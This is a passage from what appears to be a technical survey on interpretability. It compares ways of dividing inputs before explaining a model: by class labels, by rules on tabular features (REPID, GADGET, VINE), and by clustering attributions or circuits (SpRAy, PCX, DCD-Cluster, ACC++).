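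Papyan then removed one component at a time from the pooled matrix and checked which eigenvalues disappeared. Removing the class means eliminated the C largest outliers, where C is the number of classes. Removing the differences between cross-class means eliminated a group of roughly C² eigenvalues, and removing the variation within each class and label eliminated the main cluster. Papyan concludes that the eigenvalues reflect this structure but do not explain it, and that researchers should measure the means and covariances directly. If the class means are small, or if there are more classes than dimensions, the outliers may not be visible even though the class means differ.

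These experiments are good evidence about where the outliers come from, but they don't show how the network computes its answers, since a class mean is a statistical summary. Papyan also studied only classes of equal size. The results suggest that class labels are most useful in deeper layers, where class means stood out more clearly.

The same work directly compares pooling the classes with splitting them. KFAC, a standard approximation used in training, averages activations and derivatives separately over all inputs and then combines the averages. It therefore pairs the activations of one class with the derivatives of another. In the earlier example with animals and vehicles, this made an irrelevant weight look important. Papyan's alternative, CFAC, combines the two averages within each class before averaging over classes, which gives the correct value of 0 in that example. On real networks,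 CFAC's eigenvalues matched the true ones much better than KFAC's did in deep layers. In shallow layers the improvement depended on the dataset, and in the second layer of a CIFAR-10 network CFAC was no better than KFAC.

Classes can also emerge from an analysis that doesn't use labels. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how much each channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places) contributed to the network's highest class score on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then searched for sets of channels that tend to contribute together. Many sets matched a class, especially in the middle layers. Ablating the top 2% of channels for the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Part of the match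 may come from the method, since it measures contributions to the same output for all photographs with the same top class. The ablation is stronger evidence that the network uses different channels for different classes.

Studies also differ in how they treat misclassified images. Papyan groups images by their true class, Melander and colleagues explain the class that the network ranks highest, and Żukowska and colleagues leave misclassified images out. One of the MNIST networks classified a 2 with a flat top stroke as a 7 because the image activated the top eigenvector for 7. Grouping by true class puts this image with the 2s, although the network processed it more like a 7. The predicted class is often the better label for studying how a network reaches its answers.

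### Several mechanisms in one class

A network may have several ways of recognising images with the same label. *Cluster Paths* (2025) found that images labelled "Bald" followed different routes through a network. One route contained formal portraits of men in suits, and another contained both men and women in softer light. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) similarly argues that when a network misclassifies an image, the concepts it used may not be the ones that matter most for the class as a whole.

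Averaging within such a class causes the same problems as averaging over the whole dataset. Suppose a class's score is (a·x)² + (b·x)², with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors of its interaction matrix are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), the same blended directions as in the earlier two-class example. Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, so they can't show two patterns that overlap. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

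A large eigenvalue that remains after the researcher removes the class means is one sign that the network uses several mechanisms for a class. Another is a class circuit that fails on a recognisable part of the class. The number of eigenvectors is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training images around, the network learned similar patterns at several positions, which added eigenvectors but no new kind of computation.

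If the extra groups match a known property, such as whether an image is a drawing or a photograph, it makes sense to split the class by that property. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) does this for a model that matches images with text, comparing the circuit for dogs in quick sketches with the circuits for dogs in other styles.

### One mechanism in several classes

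Conversely, classes can share a mechanism. *FaCT* (2025) found some internal concepts specific to one class, such as a fox's head, and others that appeared across many classes, such as fur or a white shirt. Analysing each class separately means finding the same shared concept many times, each time from a fraction of the data.

When classes share a mechanism, their eigenvectors are nearly identical, or the circuit for each class works equally well on the other's images. Ablating the parts used for one class also damages performance on the other classes that depend on them. It is then better to merge the classes, at least for the layers where they agree. For example, a network may well use one fur detector for foxes and dogs in its early layers and separate the two classes only later.

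### Classes with few examples

Splitting the data also makes every estimate noisier, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of examples. Suppose an edge's scores have a standard deviation as large as their mean, which is realistic for attribution patching. The standard error is then 1.4% of the mean for the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, and 14% for the 50 validation images in an ImageNet class.

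Covariance estimates are worse affected. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 directions around their mean, so in a layer with 2,048 units, the estimated variance is zero in every other direction. If results change when the researcher draws different images from the same class, the estimates may be unreliable. Pooling similar classes helps, as does moving each class's estimate part of the way towards the pooled one. Interaction matrices avoid this sampling error because they come from the weights, but a network trained on few examples of a class may have learned accidental details of those examples. Without added noise during training, even the MNIST networks developed patterns concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image.

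### When to use another split

To check whether labels are a useful split, a researcher can calculate how much of the variance in an edge's scores lies between classes. Suppose an edge scores +0.4 on outdoor photographs and −0.4 on indoor ones, and every class contains equal numbers of both. The average is 0 in every class, so the labels explain none of the variance of 0.16, while the setting explains all of it. The averages of small classes differ somewhat by chance, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with shuffled labels. If the real labels explain little more than the shuffled ones across the edges that matter, the researcher should split the inputs by something else, such as the setting.

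## Splitting the input space by rules on its features

Class labels can only divide inputs in ways that people recorded beforehand. For models of tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements such as temperature and hour of the day, several methods search for a division automatically. They define each group by a short rule, such as "working day = yes", so a person can read the regional explanations directly.

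These methods treat the network as a black box, recording its outputs for given inputs without using its internal activations. They therefore also work on models that are not neural networks, such as random forests, and many published examples use such models.

### Average curves and individual curves

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model f uses one feature, x₁. The usual tool is the partial dependence curve, which shows the average prediction as x₁ varies. To compute it at a value v, the researcher sets x₁ to v in every row of the dataset, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the predictions:

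PD(v) = [f(v, z₁) + f(v, z₂) + … + f(v, zₙ)] / n,

where zᵢ stands for the other features in row i. Each row also has its own curve, f(v, zᵢ), which shows how the prediction for that row changes with v. Statisticians call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The partial dependence curve is their average, so it is a pooled analysis and can hide differences between them.

Individual curves can differ in height for reasons unrelated to x₁. If f = x₁ + x₃, the curve for a row with x₃ = 5 is five units above the curve for a row with x₃ = 0, although x₁ has the same effect in both. Researchers therefore subtract each curve's mean. Any remaining differences are due to interactions between x₁ and other features. Researchers measure these differences by averaging the squared distance between each centred curve and the average centred curve over all rows and all values of v.

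For example, let f = x₁ if x₂ is positive and f = −x₁ otherwise, with x₁ and x₂ independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Half of the individual curves for x₁ have a slope of 1 and the other half have a slope of −1, so the average curve is flat. The average curve for x₂ is flat too, because x₁ averages zero. Someone who saw only these two average curves would conclude that neither feature affects the prediction, although together they determine it completely.

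At x₁ = v, every individual curve is a distance |v| from the average, so the squared distance is v², and its mean over [−1, 1] is 1/3. Splitting the rows at x₂ = 0 makes all the curves within each group identical, so the mean squared distance from each group's own average is 0.

### Searching for splits

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, automated the search for such splits. Their method explains one feature at a time by growing a decision tree:

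1. Compute the centred individual curve of every row for the chosen feature.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold on it, divide the rows into two groups.
3. In each group, add up the squared distances between the group's curves and the group's own average curve. The loss of the split is the sum for both groups.
4. Keep the split with the lowest loss, then repeat the search within each group.

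They proved that this loss depends only on interactions with the chosen feature. The table shows the search results for the example above, with an irrelevant third feature x₃ added. The last column gives the average of the two groups, weighted by size.

| Split | Spread below the threshold | Spread above the threshold | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.33 |
| x₃ at any value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
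| x₂ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

REPID has to be run separately for each feature, and it usually finds different regions for each one. When it explains x₂ in this example, it can split only on the other features. The best split, at x₁ = 0, reduces the spread of the curves for x₂ from 1/3 to 1/12. Further splits on x₁ would reduce it more, but never to exactly 0.

To avoid this, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which can explain several features with a single tree. The user chooses a set S of features to explain and a set Z of features on which the tree may split. The sets can overlap. For each possible split, GADGET adds up the losses for all features in S, then picks the split with the lowest total. If S and Z both contain x₁ and x₂, it splits at x₂ = 0. The individual curves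 for x₂ change only at that point, so they are flat within each group, and the spread is 0 for both features. REPID is the special case in which S contains one feature and Z contains all the others.

A shared tree can also make unnecessary splits. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a bicycle rental model in which the effect of the hour differs between working days and days off, but that of humidity does not. A shared tree would still give humidity two curves.

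If Z contains every feature that interacts with those in S, enough splits will reduce the loss to 0. Within each region, the joint effect of the features in S is then the sum of their separate curves. Reaching 0 may take too many regions to be useful, so GADGET stops early. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a maximum depth of three to six splits. They also require each split to achieve at least a fraction γ of the previous split's reduction, and suggest a γ between 0.1 and 0.25. With γ = 0.2, if one split removes 80% of the original loss, the next must remove at least 16% of it.

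A test of GADGET used a small neural network trained on 500 rows of artificial data. The target was 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ was positive and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, plus noise. GADGET made one split, at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the loss for x₁. Apart from a constant, the network's output was about −2.9x₁ + 1.05x₃ below the split and 2.93x₁ + 1.07x₃ above it, close to the true formula.

Both methods choose one split at a time, so they can miss an interaction that only appears after two splits. Suppose f = x₁ when x₂ and x₃ have the same sign, and f = −x₁ when their signs differ. Splitting on either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves for x₁ in each group. Neither split reduces the spread of the curves, so the search may stop at once, although splitting on both features would reduce the spread to 0.

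### Correlated features

Partial dependence changes one feature without adjusting the others, which can create impossible inputs. Britton came across this in a model of bicycle rentals, which predicted unusually few rentals for spring days between July and December. No such days exist, so the model was not trained on any, and its predictions for them can be erratic. The resulting spread between individual curves looks like an interaction.

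Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce this problem by dividing the range of x₁ into short intervals and moving each row only between the ends of its own interval. The method averages the changes in prediction within each interval and adds up the averages to draw a curve. Since no row moves far, most inputs stay realistic. GADGET can use the spread of these changes in prediction as its loss.

Herbinger and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task like the artificial one above, where the correct split is on x₃. When the correlation between x₁ and x₃ was 0.7 or less, GADGET always split on x₃ first. When the correlation was 0.9 and the model was a neural network, GADGET chose the wrong feature in 9 of 30 runs with partial dependence and in none with ALE.

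GADGET can also use Shapley values, which give less weight to interactions that involve many features. In a test that needed several levels of splits, GADGET made a second-level split in only 10% of runs with Shapley values, compared with about 90% for partial dependence and ALE. Recomputing the Shapley values within each region raised the figure to 87% but required much more computation.

Correlation can also affect what the model learns. Suppose the target depends on the product of x₁ and x₂, and x₃ is almost a copy of x₂. The model may partly use x₃ in place of x₂, which produces an interaction between x₁ and x₃ that the true relationship doesn't contain. This interaction is false as a description of the data, but it may accurately describe how the model behaves.

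### Testing for interactions

Herbinger and colleagues developed a procedure called PINT to decide which features to include. It shuffles the target column so that no feature predicts the target, retrains the model on the shuffled data, and measures the spread of the individual curves for each feature. After repeating this 100 or 200 times, PINT keeps a feature only if its spread in the original model is larger than in about 95% of the retrained ones. Shuffling the target leaves the correlations between features intact, so the retrained models show how much spread correlation and noise can produce by themselves.

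In one simulation, the target was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂, x₃ was almost a copy of x₂, and x₄ was irrelevant. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x₃, and sometimes on x₄. PINT excluded both and almost always kept x₁ and x₂.

PINT is not a formal statistical test, because shuffling the target is only one of many ways to create data without interactions. Its false positive rate stays at or below 5% if the model is no more likely to learn a false interaction from the real data than from the shuffled data. Herbinger and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. The target depends on x₁·exp(x₂), and x₃ is almost equal to exp(x₂). The product x₁·x₃ is easier to learn than the true formula, so PINT reports an interaction for x₃ too often.

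The procedure also requires the training data and 100 or more training runs. This takes little compute for a random forest but is impractical for a large language model.

### An example with bicycle rentals

Herbinger and colleagues applied both procedures to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, including the hour, the weather and whether it is a working day. They used ALE because some features, such as season and temperature, are correlated. PINT found interactions only for the hour and the working day. GADGET then split once, on the working day, and removed 88% of the loss for these two features. On working days, predicted rentals peak at the morning and evening rush hours and dip in between. On days off, the pattern is roughly the opposite, and the global curve for the hour shows neither pattern accurately.

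PINT had excluded temperature, but Herbinger and colleagues suspected from general knowledge that it would matter, so they reran GADGET with temperature included. This time GADGET also split the working days by temperature, which reduced the remaining spread for the hour by a further 15%. The spread for temperature itself barely changed. A feature can therefore be useful for splitting even if its own curves are nearly uniform, and PINT may exclude such a feature when the same set serves as both S and Z.

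### Clustering first and describing afterwards

VINE, the tool by Britton described earlier, works in the opposite order. It first groups individual curves with similar slopes, using a standard clustering algorithm. For each cluster, it then looks for the threshold on one feature that best separates the cluster's rows from all others. Finally, it merges clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction and whose thresholds differ by no more than 5% of the feature's range.

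In the example with x₁ and x₂, VINE would find the rising and falling curves and describe them as "x₂ > 0" and "x₂ ≤ 0", the same result as REPID. Britton also tested whether VINE's rules use features that really interact, ranking the features by the H-statistic, which measures how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. On three datasets, 61–66% of the rules used one of the three features that interacted most with the one being explained, compared with 23–30% expected by chance.

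The REPID paper objects that VINE's users have to choose the number of clusters, and that its rules can overlap because VINE finds each one separately. Herbinger and colleagues also ran VINE on a simulated dataset in which two features changed the effect of a third. VINE grouped the curves sensibly when set to two clusters, but when set to five, it merged the clusters into three, two of which still mixed curves with different shapes. The result can therefore depend heavily on the number of clusters, though one simulated example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

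Clustering first has an advantage when no single split helps. In the example where the slope depends on whether x₂ and x₃ have the same sign, clustering easily separates the rising curves from the falling ones. VINE still couldn't describe these clusters, because its rules have only one threshold, but a deeper tree could. The rules in REPID and GADGET always describe their groups exactly, but a group may contain a mixture of curves.

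### Building the split into the model

REPID, GADGET and VINE explain an existing model. Another option is to use the regions to build a new model that is easier to understand. A common starting point is the generalised additive model (GAM), whose prediction is a constant plus one curve per feature. People can read each curve separately, but a GAM can't represent interactions. For example, if the target is 8x₂ on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest, a GAM fits roughly 2x₂, which is wrong everywhere except where x₂ = 0.

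In *Regionally Additive Models*, Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues (2023) first train a neural network and use its derivatives to find regions where each feature has nearly the same effect on every row. They then train a GAM with a separate curve for each feature and region. In the example above, x₂ gets a curve with a slope of 8 in one region and a flat curve in the other.

The table compares their model with a neural network and with models that also include a surface for each important pair of features. Errors are root mean squared, in standard deviations of the target.

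| Model | Bicycle rentals | California house prices |
|---|---|---|
| One curve per feature | 0.734 | 0.819 |
| One curve per feature and region | 0.563 | 0.754 |
| Curves and pair surfaces | 0.438 | 0.774 |
| Curves and pair surfaces, with regions | 0.412 | 0.739 |
| Neural network | 0.389 | 0.533 |

For bicycle rentals, a single split between working days and days off, with a separate hour curve for each, closed half the gap between the GAM and the neural network. For house prices, several splits closed less than a quarter of the gap. One likely reason is that prices vary smoothly with latitude and longitude together, which a few thresholds can only approximate crudely.

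*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* develops this idea further with models called CALMs, which use a separate tree for each feature and drop redundant trees. For example, an interaction between the hour and the working day increases the spread for both features, but splitting the curve for one of them is enough to represent it. On 24 datasets, CALMs never did worse than a GAM baseline. In a 25-person study, participants answered questions more accurately from CALM plots than from heat maps of feature pairs.

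The curves in such a model describe exactly how it makes its predictions, so it needs no separate explanation that could be wrong. The neural network used to find the regions may behave differently, so the curves don't explain it. Someone who needs an understandable predictor can therefore use such a model instead of a network, but it doesn't help explain a network already in use.

### Measuring how much the curves explain

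Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, present a Python package that computes both global and regional curves. Its current version reports three scores:

- Importance measures how much a feature's average curve varies.
- Heterogeneity measures how far individual effects typically differ from that average.
- Explained variance is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the curves reproduce when added together.

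For a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals, the hour has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96, so the average curve leaves out nearly as much variation as it captures. Separating working days from days off, then splitting working days by year and days off by temperature, reduces the heterogeneity to 55. One global curve per feature explains 70.3% of the variance. Splitting the hour's curve in this way adds 18.7 percentage points, and a split of the temperature curve brings the total to 90.2%.

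Effector keeps a split only if it raises the explained variance by at least one percentage point beyond the splits already accepted. Splitting the curve for the working day would add 5.5 points by itself, but doing so after splitting the curve for the hour would lower the explained variance by 4.5 points, because the explanation would count the same interaction twice. GADGET's loss would not reveal this double counting, since it measures only how similar the individual curves are.

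Explained variance, like a circuit's faithfulness, is measured over the whole dataset, so the curves could still describe a small group of rows badly despite a score of 90.2%.

The results also depend on the model. The GADGET example split the working days by temperature, whereas Effector's example split the days off by temperature. The two studies used different kinds of model, different features and different types of curve, any of which could explain this. Both split first on whether the day was a working day, as did the regionally additive model, and VINE also found that the effect of the hour differs on days off. The interaction between hour and working day is therefore much better established than the ones further down the trees.

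### Tables, pixels and tokens

These methods depend on each feature meaning something on its own. A rule such as "working day = yes" is easier to understand than "pixel 2,000 is brighter than 0.6". The same object can also appear anywhere in a photograph, so a threshold on one pixel rarely separates meaningful groups. Text has similar problems because a word can occur at any position and tokens have no natural order for a threshold to divide. Britton states that VINE works only for tabular data.

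Having many features is a further obstacle. For a model that detects spam from 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first had to reduce the list to 12. GADGET then found five regions, which reduced the loss for these features by 67%. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers. A researcher could instead describe each photograph or prompt by a few readable properties, such as whether the photograph was taken outdoors or how long the prompt is, and split on those. But the search could then find only differences that match the chosen properties.

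Even for tabular data, the rules describe a model's behaviour, not its mechanisms. A lookup table with the same outputs as a neural network would produce the same curves and regions. A network might add small numbers by one mechanism and large numbers by another, but if both gave correct answers, the individual curves would all have the same shape and no split would reveal the difference. Finding it would require measurements from inside the network.

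## Grouping inputs by how the network processed them

Class labels and rules on input features can only find groups that match a label or a readable property. Another approach is to measure what happens inside the network for each input and let a clustering algorithm form the groups. It has four steps:

1. Compute an explanation for each input, such as an attribution score for every edge.
2. Treat the explanation as a vector with one entry per score.
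3. Cluster the vectors, so that inputs with similar explanations end up together.
4. Analyse each cluster separately, for example by finding a circuit for it.

Similar inputs don't always have similar explanations. In the small ReLU network from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a simple explanation is the amount each unit adds to the output.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | From the x₁ + x₂ unit | From the x₁ − x₂ unit |
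|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0 |
| (−3, 5) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1.5) | 0 | −2.5 |

The input (1, 1.5) is 3 away from (1, −1.5) and 5.3 away from (−3, 5), so clustering the inputs would pair it with (1, −1.5). But it belongs with (−3, 5), because the network uses the same unit for both and their explanations are only 0.5 apart.

### Spectral relevance analysis

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure to image classifiers and named their version spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. They were looking for classifiers that get the right answer in a way similar to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

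Their explanations are heatmaps, which give every pixel a relevance score. To compute the scores, they start with the classifier's output and divide it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the pixels:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ / total contribution to j) · Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to it. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 10 and receives contributions of 6 and −1, which total 5. The two neurons that supplied them get 10 × 6/5 = 12 and 10 × (−1)/5 = −2. These add up to 10 again, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

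The researchers then shrink all heatmaps to the same small size and apply spectral clustering, which treats the heatmaps as nodes in a graph and connects similar ones. It builds a matrix with each node's total connection strength on the diagonal and the negative of each connection's strength elsewhere. The matrix has one eigenvalue of zero for every group with no connections to the rest, and weak connections between groups raise some of these eigenvalues slightly. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a strength of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the jump after the second one suggests two clusters.

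Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy on a classifier's heatmaps for photographs of horses. This classifier was not a neural network but a Fisher vector model, an older design that applies a linear classifier to statistics of small image patches. SpRAy found four clusters:

- heatmaps that highlight a horse and rider
- heatmaps that highlight hurdles and other riding equipment
- heatmaps that highlight a source tag (a copyright notice) in portrait-format photographs
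- heatmaps that highlight a source tag in landscape-format photographs

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag had hardly any effect on a neural network trained for the same classes. The two models had nearly the same average precision on horses, 80.5% and 81.6%, so their test scores did not reveal this difference.

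The researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. Clustering had a more convincing success with the neural network, where it revealed a pattern they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network required square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels along the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

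The four horse clusters also show a weakness of clustering heatmaps. Two of the clusters involve the same tag and probably the same mechanism. They are separate because the tag is in a different part of the resized heatmap for portrait photographs than for landscape ones.

SpRAy can also fail to separate images that differ. *This looks more like that* (2021) tested it on traffic signs with known artefacts, using a network that compares each image with several learned prototypes. In one test, SpRAy put almost all images in the same cluster and had F1-scores of 0.04 and 0.08 (1 is perfect) on two kinds of heatmap. Multi-view methods, which can keep each prototype's heatmap separate instead of joining them all into one long vector, did much better, and the best reached 0.98 in one test.

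The procedure also works on data other than images. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes it for any model whose individual predictions can be explained, and applies it to a model that predicts the strength of concrete. In one cluster, the model predicted high strength because the cement content was high. In another, it predicted low strength because the concrete was young. The review adds a step that normalises each explanation before clustering. Without this step, the explanations (1, 0) and (5, 0) are further apart than (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though the first two attribute the prediction to the same feature.

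### Clusters of internal concepts

A later method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), replaces pixels with the network's channels, each of which detects one pattern. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) introduced PCX. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) describes the steps and extends the method to models that locate objects and regions in images. Researchers first add up each channel's relevance over all positions, so every prediction gets a vector with one number per channel. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre and spread.

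The vector doesn't record positions, so a tag that activates the same channel gets the same entry wherever it appears. This also means PCX can't separate two mechanisms that use the same channels at different positions.

In ImageNet's "carton" class, PCX identified a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image as the most relevant concept for the class prototype. It also identified an outlier cluster of cartons with cats inside, where the network used cat features to support the answer "carton". The watermark shows that a typical prediction can rely on an artefact, so people need to inspect the large clusters as well as the outliers.

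### DCD-Cluster

Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging their edge scores and leave the rest of the pooled workflow unchanged. They call the general approach data-driven circuit discovery (DCD) and their clustering version DCD-Cluster. It works as follows:

1. Compute a separate attribution score for every edge on every prompt. This gives each prompt a vector with roughly ten thousand entries in GPT-2 and a million in Llama-3.1-8B.
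2. On each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Replace the scores of these edges with 1 and all others with 0.
3. Use principal components to reduce each vector to 20 numbers.
4. Choose the number of clusters, K.
5. Run k-means, which places K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
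6. Find one circuit per cluster with the usual workflow.

As an example of step 2, suppose the absolute scores on a prompt are 60, 30, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The top two edges hold 90% of the total and the top three hold 99.5%, so the vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). This prevents a few very large scores from dominating the comparison, but it also removes the signs. An edge that scores +0.4 on one group of prompts and −0.4 on another gets a 1 on both, so it can't help to separate them. If nothing else separates the groups, they will end up in the same cluster, and the scores will still cancel when the researcher averages them. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step, but they didn't test it on groups that differ only in sign.

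### DCD-Cluster against random groups

A circuit that works well on its own cluster is weak evidence that the cluster is meaningful, because any division of the data produces circuits that differ somewhat. Rai and colleagues therefore also divided the prompts randomly into groups of the same number and sizes as the clusters, and found a circuit for each group.

The first experiments used mixtures of different tasks, with about 1,000 prompts per model. The GPT-2 mixture contained name prompts ("John gave a drink to") and repeated sequences, each in three variants. DCD-Cluster produced seven clusters, four with only name prompts and three with only sequences. The sequence circuits were highly faithful on sequences but scored near zero on almost all name prompts, and the name circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks. In Qwen and Llama, each cluster again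 contained prompts from only one task.

Prompts from different tasks are easy to tell apart, so Rai and colleagues also tested mixtures of variants within one task. They focused on seven pairs in which each variant's circuit had failed on the other's prompts. DCD-Cluster mostly put the two variants in different clusters for all seven pairs. Every name prompt was in a cluster dominated by one variant, as were 87–99% of entity-binding prompts, compared with 50% for random assignment.

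The circuits gave a weaker result. In four of the seven pairs, different cluster circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker, lopsided pattern. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven pairs, so DCD-Cluster's advantage is small enough to be due to chance. On the pairs that transferred in at least one direction, DCD-Cluster had no consistent advantage over random groups.

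The clusters can also separate prompts that don't need separate circuits. In Llama, they perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words. Yet on sums in words, the circuit for symbols scored 1.00 and the circuit for words scored 0.97. On sums in symbols, the circuit for words scored 0.90 and the circuit for symbols scored 0.93. In GPT-2, sequences in which the last name alone determines the next one made up 189 of the 196 prompts in one cluster, although circuits for the different kinds of sequence also worked on each other's prompts. A change in wording can evidently alter which edges have high scores without changing what a circuit needs to contain.

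In another case, the clusters help explain a failed transfer. Qwen's circuit for lists separated by full stops scored only 0.53 on lists separated by commas, where the comma circuit scored 1.10. A poor search for the full-stop circuit could explain this, since that circuit scored just 0.45 on its own prompts. DCD-Cluster put equal numbers of both kinds of list in each cluster, which supports this simpler explanation over the possibility that Qwen uses a different mechanism for each kind.

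Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The clusters help researchers choose which groups to compare, but the comparison itself needs a separate test.

### One circuit per prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) cluster whole circuits instead of lists of scores. Their method, ACC++, finds a circuit for each prompt by tracing why attention heads attend where they do.

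An attention head compares the vector x at the current position with the vector x′ at an earlier position. The score is xᵀΩx′, where Ω is a fixed matrix for that head. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of matching directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ:

score = σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·x′) + σ₂(u₂·x)(v₂·x′) + …

The score is high when x has a large value along some uₖ and x′ has a large value along the matching vₖ. x is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each term is a sum of contributions from single components. Franco and colleagues define a signal as the part of one component's output that lies along one of these directions.

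ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, starting with the most important, until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 0, so the weight on the first is 0.95. If one signal supplies 2.5 of the 3 points and the threshold is 0.75, removing that signal lowers the score to 0.5 and the weight to 0.62, so ACC++ selects only that signal for the circuit. The process requires no counterfactual prompt, and ACC++ repeats it for the attention heads that supplied the selected signals, working backwards through the network.

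Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts like "John gave a drink to", with 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced the circuit for each one that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edges and directions and measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard index. They then clustered the circuits by average linkage, which starts with each circuit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their circuits.

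The clusters differed between models. In GPT-2, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with prompts that name the recipient first in one cluster and prompts that name the giver first in the other. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller clusters that matched the prompts' wording. Gemma-2 2B had no clean clusters of either kind.

DCD-Cluster gave a similar result for GPT-2, although it uses different scores and a different clustering algorithm. Most recipient-first prompts fell into one cluster and most giver-first prompts into another. In Qwen and Llama, prompts with either name order fell into the same cluster. The split by name order therefore looks real for GPT-2, but it doesn't seem to be a general property of language models.

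### The same heads with different signals

To compare the two GPT-2 clusters, Franco and colleagues represented each by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. Because this circuit comes from a single prompt, it can't merge the mechanisms of different prompts as an averaged circuit can, but it may include details specific to that prompt.

Many heads received nearly the same signals in both representatives. An important exception was head 9 in layer 9, which copies the recipient's name to the end of the prompt. It appeared in both circuits, but the signals it received at the last word, "to", pointed in partly opposite directions.

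In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and the match leads the copying head to attend to "Kelly". When the recipient is named first, this cue would select the wrong name. The copying head instead receives more general signals about words in parallel structures.

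A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals after looking at text where each signal was strong. In a larger test, such descriptions reliably distinguished strong examples from random ones for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The finding that the signals differ is more secure than these descriptions because it comes from comparing the vectors directly.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages when they traced 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used mostly the same heads and feed-forward layers in every language. The circuits clustered first by sentence structure and then, within each structure, by language, because many signals were specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages were also more similar, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit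 distance and genetic distance (how distantly related two languages are). Four languages give only six pairs, so the researchers call this result suggestive.

ACC++ explains only the attention part of the computation. Its trace stops at any feed-forward layer that supplies a signal, so two prompts could have identical ACC++ circuits even if their feed-forward layers produced the signals differently.

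### What to cluster on

What the vectors include determines which differences the clusters can show. Franco and colleagues clustered the same prompts using components alone, then edges, then edges with directions, and the templates separated better at each step. This fits the result above that heads can stay the same while their signals change, and Li and Subramani's finding that even unrelated tasks share many components.

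Dividing the network into finer parts does not always give better groups. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of single neurons had little in common even within a task, so clustering on neurons could produce many tiny groups. Franco and colleagues judged separation by known templates, but a vector that recorded every detail of the wording would separate those templates perfectly even if the network used the same mechanism for all of them.

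The attribution scores have to be accurate. Rai and colleagues compared two attribution methods on single variants. With plain attribution patching, 17 of 59 circuits had faithfulness below 0.3 on their own variant. With the more careful method they used for clustering, all 69 circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. If a method can't find a working circuit for a uniform set of prompts, clusters of its scores are unlikely to reflect mechanisms.

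### Which distance to use

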